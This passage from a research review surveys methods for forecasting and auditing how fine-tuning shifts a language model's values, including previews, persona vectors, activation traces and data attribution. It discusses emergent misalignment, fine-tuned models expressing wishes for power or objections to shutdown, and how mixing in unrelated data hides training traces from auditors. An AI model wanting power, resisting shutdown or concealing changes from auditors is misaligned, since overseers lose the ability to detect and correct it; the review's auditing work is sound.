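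For Econ-Left, the preview correctly predicted the direction of every change and about three quarters of the size. For Econ-Right, it showed almost no change on average, with shifts to the left on four subjects where training moved the model right. An auditor relying on it would have expected the model's views on crime to become slightly more lenient, but they became much harsher.

Splitting the previews' shifts into a common part and an opposed part suggests a reason. In the previews, the common part was a leftward shift of 0.07 and the opposed part was 0.08. After training, the common part was close to zero and the opposed part was 0.20. GPT-4.1 starts slightly left of centre, so a prompt that tells it to answer with a perspective may bring out its own lean as well as that of the examples. The Econ-Right preview was still to the right of the Econ-Left preview on all ten subjects. Comparing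 a preview with one that uses opposite or neutral examples might therefore predict direction better than comparing it with the model's ordinary answers.

The preview did not predict which subjects would shift most. Across the ten subjects, the correlation between the previewed and actual shifts was 0.22 for Econ-Left and −0.48 for Econ-Right, and with so few subjects neither is reliably different from zero.

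The preview also missed most or all of the shift for two other datasets, even on questions about their own topic. Training on Music-Classical moved the model right by 0.18 on new questions about music, but the preview showed no movement. Training on Food-Scientish, which gives accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, moved the model 0.48 towards credulity, but the preview moved by 0.10. The researchers report no preview for the country and hip-hop datasets.

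The format of the prompt doesn't explain the shortfall, since Graham and colleagues got similar results when they presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation or replaced the answers with ones written by the fine-tuned model. They found the largest gaps on outputs that safety training would normally suppress, and a few examples in a prompt can't override that training. Another possible reason is that five answers are much weaker evidence about a speaker than the 200 in a full economics dataset.

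### Two outside datasets

Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on data from other research groups. One dataset contains 600 short answers in which a model claims to be conscious. Its creators had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it, mixed with ordinary data, and then checked for 20 related attitudes, such as wanting a memory or objecting to being shut down. The fine-tuned model expressed these attitudes 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% in a preview with ten examples. An instruction to pretend to be conscious produced a rate of 82.3%, so the examples predicted the effect of fine-tuning much better than a description of the persona did.

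The averages agree better than the individual attitudes do:

| Attitude | Trained | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about humans | 94% | 100% |
| Thinks AI that improves itself is good on balance | 94% | 50% |
| Wants more power | 51% | 87% |
| Is sad when a conversation ends | 24% | 2% |
| Wants more autonomy | 9% | 9% |

The preview was off by 14 percentage points on average, but its rates correlated at 0.78 with the real ones across the 20 attitudes, so it separated common attitudes from rare ones fairly well. Some of that agreement may come from attitudes the original model already expressed, because these figures are rates rather than changes from that model.

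On the other dataset, insecure code, the preview scored 94.2 out of 100 for alignment across the eight main questions, compared with 87.8 for the fine-tuned model. Betley and colleagues had already found that examples of insecure code in the prompt don't cause misalignment. The researchers describe the preview as correctly failing to reproduce the effect, since they expected that prompting couldn't break safety training. But an auditor relying on the preview would have had no warning, so a preview that shows no shift is only weak reassurance, even though one that does show a shift is a good reason to worry.

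### Adding the data to the model's internal activity

A prompt holds only a few examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, found a way to use many more without training. They ran each training example through the original model, recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, and averaged the results:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ) ÷ n.

Then they put test questions to the same model and added this average to its activity at every layer:

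new activity = ordinary activity + α × h,

where α sets the strength. How often the model shows the unwanted behaviour under this treatment is the forecast.

Most of the test datasets make a model favour something they never mention, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. The researchers asked for the model's favourite animal, leader or place and counted the answers that named the target:

| Model and target | Original | Forecast | After training |
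|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pandas | – | 23.2% | 63.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK on Qwen3-14B were good. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but missed most of the effect. The forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction, predicting a stronger preference when training nearly eliminated it. Training on ordinary data also eliminated this preference, so it was apparently fragile.

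Keyword searches and GPT-4o reviews found nothing in any of these datasets. The comparison favors the new method because people and language models had already removed the examples that seemed related to the target. A keyword search would do better on an unfiltered dataset with an obvious slant.

A more serious problem is how the researchers chose α. They tried values between 0 and 8 and used the best result as the forecast, but someone making a real forecast has no trained model to show which result is best. The forecast depends heavily on α. With 32 examples of the Reagan data, it was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model starts to write nonsense.

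Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions. For instructions that never touched on safety, training raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the forecast was 52.1%. Subtracting the average instead of adding it left the rate about the same or lowered it, as one would hope. For instructions that did discuss safety, however, subtracting the average raised the rate to between 46% and 48%, at least as high as adding it did. This increase seems to come more from a general disturbance of the model than from the content of the data.

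The method took 449 seconds of computing time to make a forecast for pandas, compared with 2,519 for training, and four examples were enough to show the direction for Reagan. But it needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-4.1. These hidden preferences also have little to do with culture, and nobody has reported using the method on a coded dataset such as the country fan's answers.

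### Projection onto persona vectors

A forecast can also start from a particular trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and others introduced a method for finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. One collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts the average activity of the second group from that of the first. The result is the *persona vector* v. To screen a dataset, one runs it through the untrained model and calculates how far its average activity h lies along that direction:

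projection = (h · v) ÷ |v|.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers and the trait vector v is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. If the training answers average (3, 1), their projection onto v is (12 + 3) ÷ 5 = 3. If ordinary answers to the same questions average (1, 1), their projection is (4 + 3) ÷ 5 = 1.4. The training answers' projection is 1.6 higher, so one would expect training on them to strengthen the trait.

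*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) includes a demanding test of this idea, comparing two kinds of training text that implant the same false facts in a model. For each of seven facts, the researchers projected both kinds of text onto eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. The vectors perfectly separated new examples of each trait, but only the flattery vector distinguished the two kinds of text on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers considered flattery the hardest of the traits to interpret as a sign of misalignment, and they would not expect the same signal in text written another way.

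The method covers only traits that someone has chosen in advance, as its inventors point out. A developer who suspected that music data might shift a model's politics could build a vector for conservatism and project the country fan's answers onto it, but one who screened only for flattery and deceit would miss any political shift.

### Distance from the training data

Some methods don't need a named trait. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, forecast which questions will get harmful answers after training on harmful data. They averaged the untrained model's activity over all the training prompts and measured how far each test question was from that average:

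distance = 1 − cos(activity on the question, average activity on the training prompts).

The study tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a malicious answer was possible. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the questions closest to the training data weren't simply ones that attract bad answers.

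The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the noise in individual answers. They also reported the result from the model's best layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three bad-advice datasets, but not the insecure-code one, the closest questions were also the most open-ended. Open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers, and this may explain part of the correlation.

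Li and colleagues see their results as evidence against the persona explanation. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers did not vary with distance. If fine-tuning switched on such a character, distance shouldn't matter after fine-tuning either. This is evidence against a complete switch of persona, but it is compatible with an inferred speaker who influences the model's answers more on familiar topics.

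The distance between training and test prompts can suggest where to look for cultural spillover, but not how the model will change. Econ-Right and Econ-Left use the same 200 questions, so every test question is equally far from both, yet the two datasets moved the model in opposite directions.

### Value representations

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closest to a large test of premise 4 in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They studied how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others, and whether anything measured before training predicts these changes. They took their 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

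They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values, using two kinds of fine-tuning. To test a copy, they gave it dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions and recorded how often it took the side of a given value. If that share was a before training and a′ afterwards, the spillover is

G = (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the share rose, and G = (a′ − a) ÷ a if it fell.

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's support for fairness from 60% to 80% of the dilemmas. This closes half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30%, halfway to zero, would give −0.5.

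The researchers then represented each value as a vector in several ways and correlated the cosine between two values with the spillover between them:

- *From descriptions.* A separate language program turned a short text about each value into a vector. The correlation was 0.05.
- *From written answers.* The same program processed answers that support the value and answers that oppose it, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. This did substantially better.
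- *From the model's internal activity.* They took the difference in the untrained model's activity on the supporting and opposing answers, as for a persona vector. The best methods of this kind reached 0.45.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict any difference between spillover from honesty to fairness and spillover from fairness to honesty. This limitation doesn't matter much, because a perfect symmetric forecast would still have reached 0.89.

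Like the WEAT, the comparison of descriptions measures distances between pieces of text about two concepts. Its failure casts doubt on premise 4, because the descriptions of two values can be close in meaning while training on one hardly affects the other. But the two methods differ in important ways. The WEAT contrasts two opposite sets of words, such as "conservative" and "liberal", while the description vectors involve no such contrast. The description vectors also come from a different program rather than from the model being trained.

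A correlation of 0.45 is useful, but it leaves about 80% of the variation in the ranking unexplained. The links here are also between one value and another. Anyone who trains a model on honesty intends to change its values, whereas the country fan's answers are only supposed to be about music.

The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all four base models, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. An auditor of a closed model might therefore be able to use similarities measured in an open one, if the pattern also holds across companies whose models differ more than these four do.

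### From the trained topic to other topics

The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between behaviour on trained and untrained topics is also a forecasting tool. In symbols,

Φ⁻¹(rate on the untrained topic) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into its position on a bell curve, and a and b are constants for each pair of topics. This is called a *probit-linear* relation. Someone who has fitted the line on a few models can measure how often a new model gives unsafe medical advice and read off how often it will give unsafe advice on do-it-yourself.

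To check this, the researchers fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth model's rates. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in those rates for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice, with large differences between models for unsafe advice. When the researchers trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

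An error in the slope matters in practice. If the rate rises from 50% to 84% on the trained topic and starts at 20% on an untrained topic, a slope of 0.5 predicts that the untrained rate will rise to 37%, while a slope of 0.16 predicts that it will rise to 25%.

The line needs the rate on the trained topic, which is known only after training, so it isn't strictly a forecast before training. The few-shot preview might estimate that rate, since it often recovers most of the change within the topic, but no one has tried combining the two. The line also describes how one trait spreads from topic to topic. Musical taste and views on prison sentences are different traits, and nobody has plotted one against the other.

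### Experts and language models as forecasters

People could also read the training data and guess its effects, but the experts in a pre-registered survey described by Soligo and colleagues failed to foresee emergent misalignment. Experts may find a cultural link easier to guess than a link between insecure code and murder, because they share the culture. The survey was about insecure code, so it can't show whether this is true.

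Language models also predict these effects poorly. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will significantly increase a certain failure. They scored forecasters by *AUROC*, the probability that a case where the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when shown 100 of the training examples. Models predicting the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

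A more structured method reached 0.80. An agent searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and writes a report. A second model then scores how coherently the data push towards a given failure, and the method uses the highest score across all failures to measure how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it before fine-tuning. The average squared error of its forecasts was 0.134, a modest improvement on the 0.172 that would come from always forecasting 22%, the share of cases in which a failure increased.

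Of the two dataset scores, the combined forecast relies almost entirely on breadth, so it mainly detects bad datasets rather than links between topics. An agent looking for corruption would probably find none in a conversation about Johnny Cash, and the forecast would then predict little unintended value change.

### The same data on different checkpoints

All these methods assume that the effect of a dataset on a model is stable enough to predict. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that this effect can change during pretraining. They fine-tuned *checkpoints* of OLMo 3, copies saved at different stages of pretraining, on the insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints. Each result is an average over four runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to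 explain it.

A related test shows where the instability might come from. The researchers gave checkpoints roughly 100 unremarkable facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, written as if the model were that person. From two trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, the largest OLMo 3 model identified Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Spillover through an inferred speaker depends on two separate steps, inferring who the speaker is and answering as that person would, and the model did the first much more reliably.

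*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports more stability in the same model family. Persona vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still steered the finished assistant. The two findings are compatible because a direction for a trait can exist throughout pretraining even if some checkpoints don't use it when trained on new data.

Most developers fine-tune finished models and never see these checkpoints. But a company that replaces one version of a model with the next faces a similar problem, because a forecast for the old version may not hold for the new one. Unlike a forecast from the dataset alone, a measurement on the exact model could account for differences between versions, although nobody has checked whether any of the methods above would have predicted which checkpoints got worse.

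### The missing test

No published study appears to have used a score like the IAT's or the WEAT's to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's values. The nearest results come from description vectors, which compare texts about values, and from studies such as Andric's, which compare association scores with behaviour without fine-tuning the model between the two measurements. The version of Premise 4 that the argument depends on is therefore untested.

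A direct test with many concepts, not only country music, would go roughly like this:

1. *Choose the concepts and the questions.* Take 30 tastes or hobbies, such as country music, golf and yoga, and 20 questions about values, such as whether prison sentences should be longer. This gives 600 pairs. The concepts should be about equally popular and equally pleasant, according to both people and the model, because unpopular tastes can cause hostile answers whatever their politics. Their associations should vary widely, since scores bunched near the maximum can't predict anything.
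2. *Score every association in the untrained model.* Use at least two tests and reword the items, to find out how reliable the scores are.
3. *Run the few-shot preview for every pair,* with a neutral concept for comparison.
4. *Fine-tune on each concept separately,* with the same number of examples, the same kinds of question and equally strong opinions, and repeat each run five times.
5. *Measure the shift on every question* with forced choices, which avoid a biased judge, and with a smaller set of open answers that people score.

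The answers in the datasets should also have similar lengths. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. Most of the apparent cure came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

One of the association tests should use the training answers themselves, not just the concept names, because a model may respond to the kind of person the answers suggest. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) uses a suitable format, in which the model reads two texts, one in dialect by one writer and one in standard German by another, and assigns each adjective on a list to one of the writers. Here, the writers could be the country fan and a fan of something neutral, and the list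 could contain five conservative and five liberal words. The score uses the formula from the prompted word association test. If the country fan gets four of the conservative words and the other fan gets four of the liberal ones, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6.

Some questions will shift after almost any training. To remove this, one can subtract the average over all the concepts:

adjusted shift = shift on the question after this concept − average shift on the question after all concepts.

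If a model's support for longer prison sentences rises by 10 points after fine-tuning on country music, 6 after golf and 2 after chess, the average rise is 6. Subtracting that average leaves adjusted shifts of +4, 0 and −4. Only these differences could be due to what the model associates with each hobby.

Repeated runs matter because a single run may be mostly noise. If r is the reliability of the shift after one run, the average of k runs has a reliability of

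k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.4, using five runs raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.77. The 600 pairs are equivalent to fewer than 600 independent observations because each concept appears in 20 of them. If results for the same concept have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction divides 600 by 1 + 19 × 0.2. This gives an effective sample size of 125, which is still enough to detect a correlation of about 0.25.

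The decisive test is whether the association score improves on predictions made from the preview alone. The researchers would fit one statistical model to predict the adjusted shifts from the preview and another to predict them from the preview and the association score together, then test both on concepts left out of the fitting. If adding the score doesn't improve the predictions, an auditor has no reason to use it, even if it correlates with the shifts on its own. The researchers could test distance and projection the same way on an open model.

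Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma-3 12B in about 1.3 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 150 runs in this design would take only about 12 hours. However, the effects on Gemma were weaker than on GPT-4.1, so if the experiment found no effect, it would need to be repeated on a more responsive model.

Even a good forecast wouldn't prove that the associations cause the spillover, as Steed and colleagues' work on older models showed. To test causation, researchers could invent a genre of music. They would train half the copies of a model on articles in which the genre's fans tend to be conservative, and the other half on the same articles with liberal fans. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same enthusiastic conversations about the music. If the two halves moved apart politically during fine-tuning, the association would have to be the cause, since nothing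 else differs between them. A null result would be harder to interpret, because an association learned from a few hundred articles may be much weaker than one learned from decades of writing.

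## Auditing a dataset and a fine-tuned model

The argument's last premise is that someone with access to the dataset and the model could catch an unwanted change before release. Their audit would have to find the change in time, show that the dataset caused it, and raise few enough false alarms that people still act on correct warnings.

Suppose a bank plans to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 62 answers about portfolio allocation, revenue forecasts and pricing. Graham and colleagues' Econ-Right-Applied dataset fits this description and has a balanced counterpart, so we have real results for several steps of the bank's audit.

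### From the raw data to a trained model

An audit starts with reading the dataset. Graham and colleagues used keyword filters and manual review to keep each dataset on topic, but fine-tuning on the finance answers still moved the model to the right. Reviewers should therefore look beyond off-topic remarks for subtler signs, such as a moral judgement or a recurring complaint about regulation.

The auditor should also find out whether a model wrote the answers, and which one. Companies often generate training data with a larger model, and the new model can pick up the larger one's values along with its style. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mostly reflected the opinions of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The models came to favour the larger group, even on questions outside the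 training data. The researchers then trained smaller models on the output of some of these models. The smaller models acquired the same preferences, although their training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A content screen would have found nothing in such data, so it is better to test the model that generated it.

Next, the auditor lists the opinions and groups that the data might be linked to. People who know the culture can say what kind of person would give these answers and what else that person probably believes. For the finance answers, they might mention support for lower taxes and longer prison sentences, and doubts about climate policy. Association tests can add links that these people missed. The auditor can use a forecast, such as a few-shot preview, to move some items up the list but shouldn't use it to remove any, since previews have missed large shifts.

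The bank then fine-tunes the model, plus a control model on balanced answers to the same questions. With 62 examples, this costs little. Saving copies of the model during training also helps. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses such copies to track how far a model's expressed values move and when, for example from a neutral stance on stopping immigration to support for it. If an unwanted shift appears only late in training, the bank may be able to avoid it by stopping earlier.

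### Comparing the new model with the original

The auditor asks the original model and the fine-tuned one the same questions. *Near questions* cover the trained topic and show whether the training worked. *Far questions* cover everything on the list, from criminal justice to choosing a holiday. The negative controls should show no change.

These are the shifts on five far subjects after training on the finance answers, where a negative number is a move to the right. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

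| Subject | Right-leaning finance answers | Balanced finance answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western politics | −0.21 (−0.30 to −0.12) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| Environment | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
| Criminal justice | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.04) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.02) |
| Cultural taste | −0.09 (−0.13 to −0.05) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Personal relationships | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

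Graham and colleagues found that the right-leaning answers moved the model significantly on all ten subjects they tested, while the balanced answers moved it significantly only on the environment, and by much less. The shift must therefore come from the slant of the answers rather than from fine-tuning on finance alone. The bank could detect the change in its chatbot without the balanced model, but it needs that comparison to identify the cause.

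The judge model that produced these scores may share the associations being tested, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with forced choices that a simple program can score. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 questions with a left-coded and a right-coded option, asked each one ten times and counted the answer letters. The model trained on right-leaning finance answers chose the left-coded option 31% of the time, and the one trained on left-leaning finance answers chose it 78% of the time. On criminal justice, the figures were 38% and 100%. The two methods agree on the direction of the shift, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the judge model. But forced choices can exaggerate weak preferences, so they are better evidence of the shift's direction than of its size.

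### False alarms

An auditor usually flags a subject when its confidence interval excludes zero. To get the intervals above, Graham and colleagues averaged five answers to each question, drew 10,000 random samples of the questions, and took the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Even if the training had no effect on a subject, such an interval would exclude zero about 5% of the time.

With a long list, these errors add up. If the auditor tests 40 value dimensions and none of them has really changed, the expected number of false alarms is

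40 × 0.05 = 2.

If an audit runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A company that fine-tuned and audited a model every week would get about 100 false alarms a year, and its staff would probably start to ignore them.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each dimension then has to pass at 0.125%, which makes real shifts harder to detect. Another option is to keep the 5% threshold and test every flagged dimension again with new questions. Suppose that 4 of the 40 dimensions have really shifted, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the 5% level:

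| Procedure | Real shifts found, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| One test at 0.125% | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| One test at 5%, then a second on new questions | 2.6 | 0.09 |

The second round removes nearly all the false alarms and finds twice as many real shifts as the strict threshold. It adds little work, because only about five dimensions need new questions.

Testing the model on new questions doesn't protect against a fluke in training. The confidence intervals reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, so one odd run could produce a shift that shows up on every new question. To rule this out, the bank would have to fine-tune the model again with the examples in a different order.

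Graham and colleagues found that balanced economics answers in academic prose moved the model by −0.02 on cultural taste, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.01. This change is statistically significant but almost certainly too small to matter. To avoid flagging such changes, the auditor should set a minimum size, such as 0.05 on this scale, before looking at the results.

It also helps to run the whole audit on two copies of the original model, because any difference it reports between them must be a false positive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a similar null test for a method that compares the internal features of two models. The method picked out features only when the models differed.

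### Reading traces of training inside the model

An auditor who only questions a model can find only the changes that show up in its answers. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity can also look for changes there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes this activity even on text unrelated to the dataset.

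They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activity in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they computed

δ = average of (activity of the fine-tuned model − activity of the original model).

Suppose the activity has only two numbers. Fine-tuning changes it from (5, 1) to (5, 3) on one text and from (0, 4) to (1, 6) on another. The differences are (0, 2) and (1, 2), and their average, δ, is (0.5, 2). The subtraction removes most of what is specific to each text, and the average shows what fine-tuning has added across texts.

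The researchers then interpreted δ with Patchscope, a tool that inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which words the model produces. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic. The researchers also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

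To check that these traces were informative, researchers gave them to GPT-5 and had it guess what each of 33 models had learned. With the traces and five questions to each pair of models, GPT-5 got at least the broad idea for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30% with the traces and 1% without them.

Identifying the broad idea was an easy test. For models trained on bad advice, GPT-5 passed if it identified either the subject or the fact that the advice was bad. The bank's auditor has the dataset, so they already know it is about finance. A trace of something the data never mention would be more useful. The one example is a model that expressed a love of cats after training on lists of numbers, where GPT-5 identified cats from the traces alone. Nobody has reported whether conservatism would show up in the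 same way after training on finance answers.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking in every context. When they removed the change along δ, all three models they tested predicted the training data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Broad chat training, whose examples share no single topic, left few traces or none.

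A model can therefore change without leaving a readable trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The oracles succeeded 41.1% of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers. Companies often generate training data this way, so a bank that relied on traces would be worst at detecting changes in a very common case.

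The best results in that study also required the original model for comparison. The bank can see only the original GPT-4.1's answers, so it couldn't use these methods. Owners of open models could use them, and could also try *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' next-token scores on unrelated text.

### Tracing a shift to training examples

A control model can show that a dataset caused a shift, but not which examples did. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each example contributed. The usual approach measures whether training on an example pushes the weights in the same direction as strengthening the unwanted behaviour would:

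influence ≈ cos(gradient of the example, gradient of the behaviour).

This is the gradient overlap that explains spillover between topics in a linear model. More complex versions also account for how sensitive the model is to a change in each direction.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used attribution to trace changes in cultural values. They fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model, on the same texts from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They also used English news articles. They tested the model in 13 languages with 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences based on the World Values Survey, such as one about whether it is important or unimportant to do interesting work.

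Training on 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 35% of the answers for Wikipedia and the news, and between 9% and 43% for the religious texts. Fewer than 5% of the most influential examples matched across training languages. If the content of a Bible verse had caused a change, its Korean and Russian versions should both have influenced that change. Within one training language, the same examples often influenced the answers in several test languages, with an overlap of up to 62% for Russian. Choenni and colleagues concluded that the meaning of the training text might not be the main reason for the shifts.

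That is a reason not to assume every change has a cultural explanation, although the evidence is limited. The model was tiny, its original answers matched the human surveys poorly, and many of the changes may have been noise. The researchers also didn't retrain the model without the influential examples, so they couldn't confirm that those examples mattered.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did run that check. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They scored every example for influence, removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection:

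| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

So the influence scores are informative. A separate program that rated how harmful each example was did worse, and removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. An auditor who deletes the worst-looking answers may therefore delete the wrong ones. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks examples by their effect on a trait and checks the ranking by retraining. It reports that examples within one category of bad data differ in their effect.

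The table also shows that removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, and that training on a random 5% was enough to produce all of it. The effect is spread across the dataset, and it is probably spread across the bank's 62 answers too if each one is weak evidence about the speaker. Influence scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so the bank couldn't expect scores computed on an open model to work equally well for GPT-4.1.

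A full attribution would also have to cover pretraining, because a coded dataset contains only one side of the link. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a way to look for the other side. The researchers identified features that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens, searched an open collection of pretraining text for documents connected with them, and fine-tuned models on those documents to test whether they also caused misalignment. An auditor could search in the same way for texts that connect finance with views on crime, but would have to use a substitute collection if the developer keeps its pretraining data secret.

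### The goblin investigation

Most of these methods come from experiments in which the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of an unplanned change. The change was in wording rather than values, but it had spread from one training context to others.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

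The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation compared different kinds of conversation. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, that is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in all other conversations.

OpenAI's staff then examined the training by comparing pairs of outputs for the same task, one with a creature word and one without, and checking how each reward signal had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained creatures,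 some of the model's own answers became training data for later fine-tuning, and the model then produced more creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

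The reward may have favoured goblins because people associate nerds with fantasy games, although OpenAI doesn't explain the preference. Attribution worked well, since comparing contexts pointed to one personality, comparing rewards pointed to one signal, and tracking goblin mentions during training showed them spreading. Detection worked less well, because the first clear sign came in November and the cause was still unknown when the next model began training.

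A shift in values would be harder to catch than mentions of goblins. Anyone can count those with a word search, and users noticed them without being asked. No keyword would identify a slightly harsher view of prison sentences, and few of the bank's customers would ever see it. OpenAI also had the rewards, the training data and the records of what users received, which an outside auditor would usually lack.

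### Remedies

If the audit finds a shift, the bank can change the data, the training method or the finished model.

A common suggestion is to mix in unrelated examples. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models with 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks added to the 200 economics answers. The results were uneven:

| Model | Average shift without mixing | Average shift with mixing | Subjects still significantly shifted |
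|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-Left | +0.20 | +0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Econ-Right | −0.20 | −0.02 | 2 of 10 |

Mixing in generic data nearly eliminated the shift to the right but only halved the shift to the left. Extreme right-wing answers fell most of the way back to their original level, while extreme left-wing answers hardly changed. The researchers point out that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so the generic data may mainly weaken shifts against that lean. A developer who tested the mixture only on right-leaning data would think it worked much better than it does.

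Mixing in unrelated texts can also make the traces of training harder to detect. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding just one unrelated text for every ten training texts made these traces much fainter. With equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer identify even the broad topic on average. Szablewski and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Equal mixing made quirks harder to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four. Still, a model trained on a mixed dataset could keep half of its political shift and show no readable trace of the training.

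Another remedy is the penalty that Zhao and colleagues designed to protect the default persona. They add it to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss under the training prompt + D(p₀, p) with no system prompt,

where p₀ is the original model's prediction, p is the new model's, and D is the KL divergence between them. The model can change freely under the training prompt, but pays for any change in how it responds by default.

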